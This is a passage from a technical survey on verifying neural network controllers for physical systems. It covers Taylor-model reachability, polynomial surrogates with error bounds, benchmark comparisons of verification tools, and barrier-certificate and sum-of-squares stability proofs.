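In step 4, Flow* encloses the plant's motion by choosing a candidate error interval J and then checking it. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) also uses this method. By the differential equation, x(τ) equals x₀ plus the integral of f up to time τ. Repeatedly substituting an approximation into the integral gives a polynomial in x₀ and τ. Flow* then adds J to this polynomial and substitutes once more. If the new remainder lies inside J, then J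 is valid.

For example, take dx/dt = −x with x₀ between −1 and 1, a substep of 0.1 and the polynomial x₀(1 − τ + τ²/2). Substituting an error guess of ±0.001 gives ±0.00027, which is narrower than the guess, so the guess is valid. Another substitution tightens the bound to ±0.00019. A guess of ±0.0001 gives ±0.00018, which is wider than the guess, so the tool has to try a larger one. The true error is at most 0.00016.

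### Fresh surrogates or one global polynomial

Building one polynomial for the whole run would take less work, but its error interval would have to cover every state the system visits. One example is the tanh loop x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x), started from [0.4, 0.6]. The best straight line through the origin for tanh on [−0.6, 0.6] is 0.9204x, with an error of ±0.0152. The table compares the reachable set's width when the verifier uses this line throughout and when it draws a new chord at every step.

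| Control step | Exact width | New chord each step | One global line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.087 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.0037 | 0.0039 | 0.046 |

The global line does equally well in the first step. After that, each step adds the same error interval of width 0.030, so the computed set never becomes narrower than about 0.042. The new chord's error falls from 0.0036 to 0.00025 and then to 0.000003, because the set it covers keeps shrinking. A global polynomial of higher degree would lower the limit of 0.042 but not remove it.

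A global polynomial also needs a domain that contains all the reachable states, which the verifier has not yet computed. The user can guess a domain and check afterwards that every computed set stayed inside it. With a global polynomial, the verifier bounds the error only once. With fresh surrogates, it repeats the network part of the calculation at every control step, and this part takes about 60% of POLAR-Express's run time on the 12-state quadrotor. The global polynomial is also more useful for proofs over unlimited time, because they usually need a single formula.

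### How the error accumulates

Suppose the feedback acts continuously, without holding the input. The original loop follows dx/dt = f(x, κ(x)) and the surrogate loop follows dy/dt = f(y, p(y)), both from the same initial state. Let Λ be a Lipschitz constant of the surrogate loop's right-hand side, and let G be the input gain, which means that changing the input by e changes f by at most G|e|. Adding and subtracting f(x, p(x)) gives

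f(x, κ(x)) − f(y, p(y)) = [f(x, κ(x)) − f(x, p(x))] + [f(x, p(x)) − f(y, p(y))].

As long as x stays in the domain of validity, the bracket containing κ has size at most Gε. The other bracket has size at most Λd, where d is the distance between x and y. The distance therefore grows at a rate of at most Λd + Gε. It starts at zero, so Gronwall's inequality gives

d(t) ≤ (Gε/Λ)·(e^(Λt) − 1).

With Λ = 2, G = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.03 after 1 time unit, 0.27 after 2, 2.0 after 3 and 110 after 5. A more accurate polynomial helps little, because a bound of 0.03 after 5 time units would require the surrogate's error to be about 3,400 times smaller.

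The bound is just as large for many well-behaved loops, because a Lipschitz constant measures how steep the right-hand side is but ignores its sign. The equation dy/dt = −2y also has Λ = 2, although its trajectories move towards each other. If an error e of at most 0.01 acts on it, the distance obeys

d(t) ≤ 0.005·(1 − e^(−2t)),

so it never reaches 0.005. After 5 time units, the Gronwall bound is about 22,000 times too large. It can be repaired by replacing Λ with the fastest rate at which two trajectories can separate, which is −2 here. But one number then still has to cover every state in the region.

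The step-by-step calculation avoids this by treating the error as a disturbance inside the loop. Each control step multiplies earlier errors by the loop's signed slope on the current set. In the tanh loop, the first chord adds an error of 0.0036, which the next two steps multiply by about 0.22 and 0.20, leaving 0.00016. If the loop instead stretches distances by 1.5 per step, the same error is about 58 times larger after ten steps, whichever surrogate is used.

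### Splitting the initial set

A simple model shows how a wide set and a growing surrogate error can reinforce each other. Suppose the loop shrinks a set of width w to 0.8w, and the surrogate adds an error of 0.5w², which is how the error of a straight line through a curved function behaves. The next width is then

w⁺ = 0.8w + 0.5w².

Sets narrower than 0.4 shrink and wider ones grow. A set of width 0.5 grows to 4.35 in ten steps, while one of width 0.25 shrinks to 0.07. Cutting the initial set in half therefore turns a failed run into two successful ones. This threshold explains why a tool can complete the analysis for one initial set but fail within a few steps for a slightly larger one.

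The unicycle benchmark from the ARCH-COMP competition, which uses the car from Sherlock's original experiments, shows a similar gain. The car has two control inputs and reaches its goal only at the end of the 10-second run. The flowpipe tool JuliaReach proved that three of the variables meet the goal, but the set it computed for the fourth extended slightly too far. With one variable's range divided into 3 parts and another's into 8, it proved the goal for all 24 boxes in 93 seconds. The boxes are independent, so a computer could process them in parallel.

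Splitting the initial set adds little run time on a graphics processor. In a test by Shen and Chou, dividing it into 8 parts reduced the volume of the computed sets from 92 to 28 and raised the run time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

The number of parts still grows exponentially with the number of variables that need splitting. Shen and Chou's largest robot arm has 10 joints and 40 state variables, and halving just nine of those variables produces 512 parts. Using 512 parts narrowed the computed range of the arm's tip by 13% in one direction and 27% in the other. Both ranges were still about one and a half times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations, which may be narrower than the true ranges but not wider.

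Smaller boxes also don't help much if the error comes from another source. On a double pendulum with two control inputs, Sherlock's reachable sets diverged after seven control steps even when the range of every variable was cut into 30,000 pieces.

### Converting between set formats

Many tools analyze the plant with one program and the network with another, and lose dependencies between variables when they convert sets from one format to the other. In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe present a remedy for when the plant tool uses Taylor models and the network tool uses zonotopes. They implemented it in JuliaReach.

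Their conversion preserves the linear terms of the Taylor model exactly and encloses everything else in a box. Take

x₁ = 1.7 − 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6a²

x₂ = 1.2 + 0.3a + 0.8b + 0.6b²,

with a and b between −1 and 1. Each square term lies between 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 ± 0.3. The conversion therefore gives

x₁ = 2.0 − 0.5a + 0.4b ± 0.3

x₂ = 1.5 + 0.3a + 0.8b ± 0.3.

This is a structured zonotope, which is a zonotope made up of a box and as many shared generators as there are dimensions. It converts back to a Taylor model exactly, with the box as the remainder. Enclosing the whole set in a box would give x₁ = 2.0 ± 1.2 and x₂ = 1.5 ± 1.4 and lose the dependence between x₁ and x₂.

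The algorithm also avoids converting the state back by keeping the Taylor model of the state from before the conversion and replacing only the part for the control input. This preserves the relations among the state variables, including the nonlinear ones, from one control step to the next.

However, the new input model has its own variables, so the algorithm does not preserve the link between a state and the control input it produces. A polynomial surrogate preserves this link. This difference may partly explain the result on Tora below, although Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe attribute the result to coarse output sets from the network analysis.

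They compared JuliaReach with Sherlock on problems from the 2021 competition:

| Problem | States | Control inputs | Control steps | Sherlock (s) | JuliaReach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 2 | 50 | 526 | 93 |
| Tora | 4 | 1 | 20 | 30 | 2,040 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 1 | 50 | 4 | 1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 2 | 20 | diverged | 4 |
| Airplane | 12 | 6 | 20 | diverged | 29 |

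Sherlock accepts only networks with a ReLU unit at the output, so the last four comparisons use modified controllers that no longer meet the original requirements. These comparisons measure run times and the sizes of the reachable sets but do not verify safety. With the original controllers, JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse every problem in that competition.

The clearest pattern in the table is that Sherlock does worse on problems with several control inputs. It repeats its analysis for each network output, which made it slower on the unicycle, and it diverged on the two other problems with several inputs. On Tora, which has a single input, Sherlock needed no splitting, whereas JuliaReach had to split the initial set heavily.

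### POLAR-Express and six other approaches

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other approaches on 29 combinations of plant and network, plus a quadrotor whose controller switches between a fixed set of actions. POLAR-Express proved the required property in 26 of the 30 cases and reported that the property fails in the other four. The table shows run times in seconds for one Tora controller and the four plants with the most network inputs.

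| Task | Network inputs | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | JuliaReach | CORA | RINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tora, tanh | 4 | 0.55 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 2.8 | 1,980 | unknown | 3.7 | 10.1 |
| Spacecraft docking | 6 | 45.5 | unknown | 37.3 | 33.5 | crashed |
| Attitude control | 6 | 8.6 | unknown | 19.9 | 1.9 | 121 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 529 | unknown | unknown | unsound | crashed |

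CORA appears here with polynomial zonotopes. RINO uses Taylor series in time whose coefficients are intervals, and its crashes were divisions by zero.

CORA was faster than POLAR-Express on docking and attitude control, and JuliaReach was faster on docking, but POLAR-Express stands out because it also solved the quadrotor. Verisig 2.0 spent almost five hours on the quadrotor's first control step before it failed, and JuliaReach's sets grew uncontrollably after 25 steps.

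On the switching quadrotor, POLAR-Express took 13 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 961. Both store the state as a function of the initial state, so the difference must come from how they handle the network and the remainders.

"Unsound" means that the sets CORA computed for the quadrotor did not contain the simulated trajectories, as a reachable set must. Wang and colleagues also report a problem on one of the small benchmarks, but there CORA's simulations also differed from the other tools', so the cause could be a mistake in entering the model. Plotting simulations over the computed sets takes little work and would catch both kinds of error, so it is worth doing with any tool.

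The developers ran these tests themselves. They tuned every tool for each task, but they presumably know their own tool best. JuliaReach took 16 to 21 seconds on nearly all the small problems because the comparison timed the first run, which includes start-up work that JuliaReach's own measurements leave out.

The evaluation also shows the effect of two changes since POLAR. The exact error formula for ReLU units reduced the run time on one three-variable benchmark from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds and gave tighter sets. On the quadrotor, using 12 threads instead of one reduced the time for the network part from 809 to 317 seconds. On the smallest ReLU network, using 12 threads increased that time from 0.09 to 0.54 seconds, because managing the threads took longer than the calculation.

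### Intervals, star sets and linear bounds

Several methods use no polynomial of degree two or higher. The simplest, interval embedding, represents the reachable set by a box and tracks how its faces move. For each variable, the lowest value of its derivative on the box's lower face limits how fast that face can move outward. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) turns this limit into a differential equation for the lower and upper corners of the box. The equation has twice as many variables as the plant, and simulating it once gives the boxes for the whole run.

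The size of the computed reachable set depends on whether the network's output is bounded on each face of the box or over the whole box. Consider the plant dx/dt = x + u with the controller κ(x) = −3x and the starting box [−1, 1]. At the lower face x is −1, so the controller returns 3 and the face moves inward at speed 2. If the calculation instead uses the controller's range over the whole box, it has to allow for u = −3, and the face moves outward at speed 4. After one time unit, the box reaches from −0.14 to 0.14 with the face bounds and from −55 to 55 with the whole-box bounds. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, using the face never gives a larger box than using the whole set. Computing separate network bounds for every face can tighten the result further, but requires running the network analysis n times per integration step instead of once.

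However, the wrapping effect still enlarges the boxes. The plant dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ only rotates its states, so the true set keeps its size. But the sides of the box grow like e^t, reaching 535 times their initial length after one full turn. The theorem also assumes continuous feedback, so it does not directly cover a controller that holds its input between readings.

NNV represents reachable sets as star sets, each consisting of a centre plus combinations of fixed vectors whose coefficients satisfy linear inequalities. A ReLU network maps a star set exactly to a union of star sets, because each unit is linear on either side of zero. If the plant is piecewise linear and runs in discrete time, NNV can compute the reachable sets of the whole loop exactly, though the number of star sets may grow exponentially. With a nonlinear continuous plant, NNV passes its sets to a separate flowpipe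 tool and loses the link between state and input. NNV verified none of the 29 tasks in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

The network verifier α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds,

a·x + b ≤ κ(x) ≤ c·x + d,

for every x in a box. For a ReLU unit whose input lies between −1 and 1, the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5, and the lower line is αx for any α between 0 and 1. The verifier starts at the network's output and replaces one layer after another by such lines until only x remains. If the bounds are too loose, it divides the box and repeats the calculation on the parts. For the network max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), where POLAR's separate remainders gave an error of ±0.25, a single cut at zero makes both units linear and the bounds exact.

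*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use these bounds to compute reachable sets in discrete time. The verifier bounds the whole closed-loop map from one state to the next, including the plant, which preserves the interaction between plant and controller within a step. It supports products, divisions and trigonometric functions, and can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. However, each step produces a box, so repeating the calculation brings back the wrapping effect. Bounding several steps together as one function reduces this effect.

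Wang and colleagues also combined α,β-CROWN with Flow*, but they passed Flow* only the range of the control input. This combination proved none of their tasks. It was also slow, taking 1,806 seconds on cruise control, because Flow* had to integrate larger and larger sets. The network bounds were relatively tight, so the problem was reducing them to an interval. CROWN-Reach avoids this by passing on the linear functions instead.

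### Taylor models on a graphics processor

Shen and Chou go one step further and restrict the plant's Taylor models as well. Their tool DiffReach stores a set of states as

c + Az + I or c + Az + τ·Bz + I,

where z contains the initial variables and the time τ, A and B are matrices, and I is the remainder. The second form adds products of time with the other variables but leaves out products of two state variables. For n states, these matrices have on the order of n² entries, while a full quadratic model has on the order of n³. Their size is also fixed, which suits a graphics processor.

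DiffReach bounds the network using CROWN with the same slope in both bounds. This gives a polynomial of degree one plus an error interval, which is a surrogate in the usual sense. In the ReLU example, both lines have slope 0.5, and the surrogate is 0.5x + 0.25 with an error of ±0.25, the same as POLAR's at degree one.

POLAR passes Taylor models through the network. Shen and Chou inaccurately group it with earlier methods that combine flowpipes and network bounds, which they say typically convert the state to intervals between the two steps. POLAR differs from DiffReach in that it can use higher-degree polynomials, while DiffReach can process many sets at once.

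In discrete time, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a CROWN analysis that bounds all the steps together, with only slightly larger sets. On a continuous quadrotor model, it took about as long as immrax, an interval tool, and gave much tighter sets. Up to 95% of immrax's runs ended in infinitely large sets. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, DiffReach computed 100 steps of 0.02 time units in 0.2 seconds. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations.

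Long runs in continuous time remain difficult. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon of their quadrotor test fivefold, 42% of the runs with a neural network controller ended in infinitely large sets. Splitting the roll, pitch and yaw angles lowered this to 24%. In the runs that stayed finite, the median volume was still 6.2 times that of the simulated set.

### Which problems favour which method

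The choice of method depends more on the behaviour of the closed loop than on the size of the network. If the controller makes trajectories converge quickly and the variables hardly interact, a box can work, and interval embedding is the simplest choice. If the plant rotates or amplifies its state before the controller corrects it, the method has to store relations between variables, so Taylor models or polynomial zonotopes are better.

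A higher degree helps when the set is wide enough that the controller or the plant is noticeably nonlinear over it. On Tora's standard initial set, Sherlock's quadratic surrogate was practically linear, so a method with linear bounds should lose little precision there. On POLAR's quadrotor, plain Taylor models needed at least degree 3.

The choice of tool also depends on the type of network. Sherlock works well for a ReLU controller with one output and a small initial set. A layer-by-layer tool is the safer choice for controllers with several outputs or smooth activation functions. RINO and Verisig 2.0 cannot be used for ReLU controllers.

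POLAR-Express can take a few minutes, which is acceptable for a proof that has to run only once, and it has the best record on plants with 6 to 12 states. Wang and colleagues expect its run time to rise with the number of states, the length of each control step and the number of steps. POLAR-Express is too slow for a planner that needs new reachable sets several times per second. DiffReach suits this use if the horizon is short or the user can split the few variables that cause the growth.

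## Proving safety and stability for all time

A chain of flowpipes proves safety only up to the last control step that the verifier computes. The verifier can extend the proof to all time by restarting from a computed set and showing that a later set lies inside it, because the loop can then never leave the flowpipes in between. But the sets must stay tight until the trajectories settle, and the proof covers only one initial set.

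The usual alternative is to find a function of the state that proves safety or convergence by how its value changes along trajectories. For safety, this is a barrier certificate, whose value cannot go from positive to negative along any trajectory. For convergence, it is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every trajectory. In both cases the verifier checks an inequality at every state, without solving the differential equation. If the plant and the surrogate are polynomials, the inequality involves only polynomials, and the verifier can use convex optimisation to search for a suitable function.

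### Barrier conditions with the surrogate's error

A barrier certificate B satisfies B(x) ≥ 0 at every initial state and B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state. To rule out a crossing, it is enough that

∇B(x)·f(x, κ(x)) + λ(x)·B(x) ≥ 0

for every x in a region D that contains the set B ≥ 0 with some room to spare. The term ∇B·f is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory, and λ can be any polynomial. Where B = 0, the λ term vanishes and the condition says that B can't be falling.

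The network κ is not a polynomial, so the verifier replaces it with p(x) + e and requires

∇B(x)·f(x, p(x) + e) + λ(x)·B(x) ≥ 0

for every x in D and every e between −ε and ε. The network's actual error at each state is one of these values of e, so the condition also holds for the network.

Many plants are affine in the input, meaning that f(x, u) = a(x) + g(x)u. The worst error then has a simple formula, and the condition becomes

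∇B·(a + gp) + λB ≥ ε·|∇B·g|.

The right-hand side is the margin the proof must leave for the surrogate's error. It is large where B is steep in the direction the input pushes the state, and zero where the input doesn't affect B. The absolute value is not a polynomial, so the verifier can check the original condition at e = ε and e = −ε instead. These two checks are enough because the condition is linear in e. With m control inputs, there are 2^m combinations of extreme errors to check. The verifier can instead keep the errors as m additional variables, which also works for plants that are not affine in u.

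The surrogate now has to be valid on all of D, so the verifier can't fit a new one at every control step. Sherlock's integer program can still bound the surrogate's error if it uses more linear pieces, as can ReachNN's sampling if it takes more samples. The verifier can also divide D and use a separate polynomial on each part. B is still the same polynomial everywhere, but it must satisfy a separate condition for each part.

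The plant must also be polynomial. If it isn't, the verifier can enclose it in a polynomial plus an error, and treat that error as another bounded variable like e.

### Searching with sums of squares

Deciding whether a polynomial is non-negative everywhere is NP-hard, as Newton, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of Rational Polynomial State Feedback Controllers*, note. Checking whether it is a sum of squares of other polynomials is much easier. A polynomial q(z) is a sum of squares exactly when

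q(z) = v(z)ᵀ Q v(z),

where v(z) is a list of monomials and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Matching coefficients on both sides gives linear equations for the entries of Q. Finding a matrix that satisfies them is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which solvers exist.

The barrier condition only has to hold for x in D and |e| ≤ ε. Suppose D is the set where d(x) ≥ 0. The verifier looks for polynomials σ₁ and σ₂ that are themselves sums of squares and make

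∇B·f(x, p + e) + λB − σ₁·(ε² − e²) − σ₂·d

a sum of squares too. Inside the permitted range, the two subtracted terms are products of non-negative numbers, so the rest can't be negative there. The conditions on the initial and unsafe states have the same form.

Take the plant dx/dt = x + u, whose state grows exponentially without control, and a network κ that stays within 0.05 of −2x. The loop then follows

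dx/dt = −x + e, with |e| ≤ 0.05.

Suppose every state with |x| > 1 is unsafe. With B = 1 − x² and λ = 1, the left-hand side of the barrier condition is

2x² − 2xe + (1 − x²) = (x − e)² + (0.0025 − e²) + 0.9975.

None of the three terms can be negative, so the set |x| ≤ 1 is safe for all time. The proof covers every controller within 0.05 of −2x, and anyone can check it by multiplying out the brackets. The proof would also work with an error of 0.9, because the surrogate loop pushes the state inwards at speed 1 when |x| = 1.

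If p and λ are fixed, the unknown coefficients of B, σ₁ and σ₂ enter linearly, and one semidefinite program finds them. If λ is also unknown, the product λB makes the problem non-convex. A common remedy is to alternate between solving for B with λ fixed and solving for λ with B fixed.

A failed search does not prove that the system is unsafe, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares and the user has to cap the degrees. Putinar proved that a polynomial strictly positive on a bounded region (described in a suitable way) always has a certificate of this kind, but the multipliers may need a very high degree. The solver works with rounded numbers, so its answer needs a separate check before it counts as a proof.

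### Barrier certificates for network controllers

Sha, Chen and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to neural network controllers in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via Approximations*. They approximate the controller by a polynomial with a bounded error and use the approximated system to generate candidate barrier certificates. SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution, then identify which candidates are real barrier certificates. Sha and colleagues report that, on a set of benchmarks, this method was better at finding certificates than earlier work.

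When the search for a certificate is separate from the check, the search can use rounded numbers or treat the approximation error loosely, since a bad candidate will fail the check. The check must cover either the network or the polynomial with its full error interval, because a barrier certificate for the polynomial alone does not prove that the network controller is safe.

Later work uses the same combination inside a training loop. The verifier in *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems via Barrier Certificate Generation* abstracts the trained controller into a polynomial and computes a barrier certificate and the largest safe set of initial states it can find. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN Controlled Systems* (2025) also encloses the controller in a polynomial, but uses sums of squares to find a barrier certificate that is itself a neural network.

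SMT solvers become slow as networks grow. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) avoids SMT solvers by using linear functions to bound a neural barrier's value and gradient on small pieces of the state space, and splits pieces where the bounds are too loose. This method can verify larger barrier networks, and the plant need not be polynomial. However, the verified condition only requires that some permitted input keeps the system safe, so it does not show that a particular neural network controller chooses that input.

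### Why convergence needs a better error bound

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it falls along every trajectory that isn't already at the equilibrium. For the example loop, the natural choice is V = x². Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −2x² + 2xe ≤ −2|x|·(|x| − 0.05).

V falls as long as |x| exceeds 0.05. Closer to zero, the error can be larger than the controller's correction, so the inequality no longer rules out growth in V. The proof therefore shows convergence to the band |x| ≤ 0.05 but not to zero.

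No better choice of V can close this gap, because some controllers within the error bound really don't converge to zero. One is the ReLU network

κ(x) = −2·max(x − 0.025, 0) + 2·max(−x − 0.025, 0).

The network's output is zero for |x| ≤ 0.025 and never differs from −2x by more than 0.05. Near zero, the loop follows dx/dt = x, so the state drifts away from the equilibrium and settles at 0.05 or −0.05. The equilibrium is therefore unstable, though staying this close to it would be good enough for many applications.

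Suppose the verifier can instead prove that the error is proportional to the distance from the equilibrium, |e| ≤ c|x|. Then

−dV/dt = 2x² − 2xe = (x − e)² + (c²x² − e²) + (1 − c²)x².

If c is below 1, the right-hand side is positive for every x other than zero, so the state converges to zero exponentially, with |x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|·e^(−(1−c)t). The proof must fail at c = 1, because the controller κ(x) = −x then satisfies the bound and keeps the state at its initial value.

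To prove a proportional bound, the verifier has to make p match the network exactly at the equilibrium and then bound the slope of κ − p. If that slope never exceeds c in size, the error is at most c|x|. Sherlock and ReachNN bound only the value of the error, which doesn't give a proportional bound, since a smaller ε shrinks the band without removing it.

The proportional bound only has to hold near the equilibrium. In the example, the uniform bound of 0.05 brings every trajectory into any band slightly wider than |x| ≤ 0.05, and a local proof on |x| ≤ 0.06 can cover the rest. The local proof can be simple for a ReLU network. If no unit switches exactly at the equilibrium, the network is linear in some neighbourhood, and p can be that linear function with no error, but the neighbourhood must contain the band.

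The equilibrium also has to be exact. If the trained network returns 0.001 instead of 0 at x = 0, the example loop can't come to rest at zero, so the verifier has to find the true equilibrium and measure distances from there.

### Describing every neuron with polynomials

The ReLU function is not a polynomial, but polynomials can describe it exactly. If v is the weighted sum entering a unit, then y = max(v, 0) is the only number that satisfies

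y ≥ 0,  y − v ≥ 0,  y(y − v) = 0.

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, search for a Lyapunov function without approximating the controller by a polynomial. Each neuron's output becomes a variable in the sum-of-squares program, and each constraint on these variables gets its own multiplier, like the constraint on the approximation error e. For ReLU networks there is no approximation error, so a proof can show convergence to the equilibrium itself.

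Tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so they enclose it in a wedge between two lines through the origin:

(y − αv)(v − y) ≥ 0.

The number α depends on how large |v| can become. For |v| ≤ 0.6, α is tanh(0.6)/0.6, or about 0.895. The wedge narrows to a point at v = 0, so the uncertainty disappears there.

Consider the controller κ(x) = −2·tanh(x) on |x| ≤ 0.6 with the plant dx/dt = x + u. The surrogate built from the earlier global line for tanh, 0.9204x ± 0.0152, proves convergence only to |x| ≤ 0.036. The wedge proves convergence to zero, because x·dx/dt is at most (1 − 2 × 0.895)x² = −0.79x². The surrogate's result is weaker because its error bound is constant. The same line also satisfies an error bound of 0.08|x|, which is enough to prove convergence to zero.

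The wedge only helps if the neuron's input is zero at the equilibrium. Biases in the network usually make it nonzero, and the verifier then has to centre the wedge on the neuron's equilibrium value.

Newton and Papachristodoulou tested the method on small networks. For a Duffing oscillator, a spring with a cubic force term, they proved that a ReLU controller with two layers of two neurons makes every trajectory converge to the equilibrium. When they linearised the plant and enclosed the cubic term in a wedge, they could prove stability only within a radius of 0.2. This oscillator is stable without a controller, so the result mainly shows the value of keeping the plant's cubic term exact. They also tested a harder case, a three-variable plant that is unstable on its own, with a tanh controller of five layers of five neurons. For this system, a quadratic Lyapunov function gave a good approximation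 of the true region of attraction, the set of states from which the system converges.

The proof for an inverted pendulum with a tanh controller of the same size replaced θ − sin θ with a new variable and enclosed it in a wedge. It used the box |θ| ≤ 0.3, |dθ/dt| ≤ 1.4 and gave a considerably larger region of attraction than an earlier method based on a linear plant model. The pendulum's length could also vary between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, but stability was then proved only from a smaller box.

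Describing each neuron individually makes the verification problem grow with the network. A polynomial surrogate for Tora leaves five variables, four for the state and one for the error, however large the network is, while describing its 300 neurons individually gives 304. If the monomials in v(z) go up to degree 2, the matrix Q has 21 rows with the surrogate and 46,665 with the individual neurons. For the 25-neuron controllers in Newton and Papachristodoulou's experiments, Q has about 400 rows. They can also tighten the description by limiting the slope between every pair of neurons, but 25 neurons form 300 pairs and 300 neurons form 44,850.

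Larger networks are possible if the degrees stay low. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier results for networks of up to several hundred neurons. The ReLU constraints are quadratic, so with constant multipliers and a quadratic Lyapunov function, the matrix grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The paper's own version treats the plant in discrete time and includes the neurons' outputs at both the current and the next step. This doubles the number of variables but lets the Lyapunov function depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state. For a ReLU network, the Lyapunov function can then change its formula wherever the controller does.

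They also propose replacing tanh with

cx/√(1 + (cx)²), with c = 1.171,

which polynomials can describe exactly using one extra variable. The two functions differ by up to about 0.044, so a proof for the replacement does not carry over to an existing tanh network. The designer has to train the controller with the new function from the start.

Newton and colleagues' work on rational controllers suggests a compromise. The ratio 4x/(x² + 4) approximates tanh near zero, and a ratio of degree 4 follows it closely over a wider range. A surrogate of the form p(x)/q(x), with q always positive, fits into a sum-of-squares program as the equation q(x)·(u − e) = p(x). This adds one variable for the input instead of one for each neuron. Ratios can also level off for large x, as tanh does, whereas a non-constant polynomial grows without limit.

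### Local proofs and the region they cover

Most controllers are stable only in some region, and a proof for a region can go wrong in a way that has nothing to do with the network. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, give the example x⁺ = 2x, which doubles its state at every step. On the region |x| ≤ 1/2, the non-negative function

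V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5

falls at every step by at least x², and a sum-of-squares program confirms it. Yet the system is clearly unstable. V has a peak at zero, not a minimum, so the state moves down the slope and out of the region.

The standard method restricts the Lyapunov function V to functions with a minimum at the equilibrium, such as positive quadratics, then looks for the largest γ for which the set V ≤ γ fits inside the region where V decreases along trajectories. Because V decreases in this set, no trajectory can leave it, and the set is part of the region of attraction. A polynomial surrogate requires the same steps, and the set must also lie inside the surrogate's domain of validity.

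A region chosen in advance may fit the system poorly. Detailleur and colleagues therefore treat the region as an unknown too and require that no trajectory leaves it, which allows a wider choice of V. The resulting problem isn't convex, so they solve a sequence of semidefinite programs, starting from a Lyapunov function for the linearised loop that is valid in a small region. The proven region never shrinks from one program to the next.

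### Plants with sines and cosines

Robots and vehicles turn, so their equations usually contain sin θ and cos θ. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to make such plants polynomial. The search also designs a polynomial controller, so these tests involve no neural network, but the error in approximating the plant plays the same role as a surrogate's error.

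The approximate version divides the angle into sectors and replaces sine and cosine with straight lines on each. The error is up to 0.21 with 4 sectors and up to 0.019 with 16. The errors of sine and cosine are two bounded variables, so each sector needs one condition for each of the four combinations of their extreme values, which gives 16 conditions for 4 sectors and 64 for 16.

The exact version, called lifting, treats c = cos θ and s = sin θ as state variables. If the angle changes at rate ω, the chain rule gives

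dc/dt = −sω,  ds/dt = cω,  with c² + s² = 1.

These equations are polynomial and contain no approximation error. The constraint c² + s² = 1 gets a multiplier like any other constraint, and a single condition replaces all the sectors. If nothing else depends on θ itself, θ can be dropped, so lifting adds only one variable.

Chaubey and colleagues tested both versions on a vehicle with five state variables and a planar multirotor with six, using degree-4 barriers. The table gives the share of 10,000 sampled states that lie in the certified set, and the time until this share nearly reached its maximum.

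| System | Version | Certified share | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 4 sectors | 45.3% | 6.1 |
| Vehicle | 16 sectors | 51.1% | 32.8 |
| Vehicle | Lifted | 55.9% | 5.9 |
| Multirotor | 4 sectors | 49.4% | 35.4 |
| Multirotor | 16 sectors | 51.9% | 170.3 |
| Multirotor | Lifted | 56.0% | 114.4 |

Reducing the approximation error helped, but it took about five times as long, and the result was still worse than with lifting. A method that combines several barriers also worked better with lifting. With 1,000 sample states, it certified over 99% of the test states for both lifted systems, compared with 97.7% and 94.4% for the approximate ones. Two systems are a small sample, but the cause is clear. Each additional sector adds four conditions, and the errors never vanish.

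Treating θ as an ordinary number causes another problem, because θ = π and θ = −π are the same physical direction. Without an extra constraint, the vehicle's barrier had opposite signs at these two angles for 39% of the sampled pairs, marking the same state as both safe and unsafe. Lifting avoids this problem without the extra constraint.

Verifying a neural network controller on a lifted plant still requires a surrogate, which can be a polynomial in c, s and the other state variables. This works best if the network also takes c and s as inputs. A network that takes θ as an input may return different outputs at π and −π, and no polynomial in c and s can reproduce that jump.

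### When the controller holds its input

The continuous-time conditions assume that the controller reacts at every instant. Holding the input for a control step of length δ can destabilise a loop that satisfies them. In the example with κ(x) = −2x exactly, the next measured state is

x⁺ = (2 − e^δ)x.

The state shrinks only if δ is below ln 3, about 1.1. With δ = 1.2, every control step multiplies the state by −1.32, even though V = x² proves that the loop converges under continuous control.

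One solution is to state the conditions for the discrete-time map from one reading to the next, as Detailleur and colleagues do, although safety between readings must then be proved separately. Discrete-time maps are also hard to combine with lifting. If the verifier approximates the motion by a single straight step, c² + s² increases from 1 to 1 + ω²δ², so the new state no longer corresponds to any angle.

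Chaubey and colleagues keep the continuous-time plant and add a margin. At each reading they require

dB/dt + γB ≥ δη/2,

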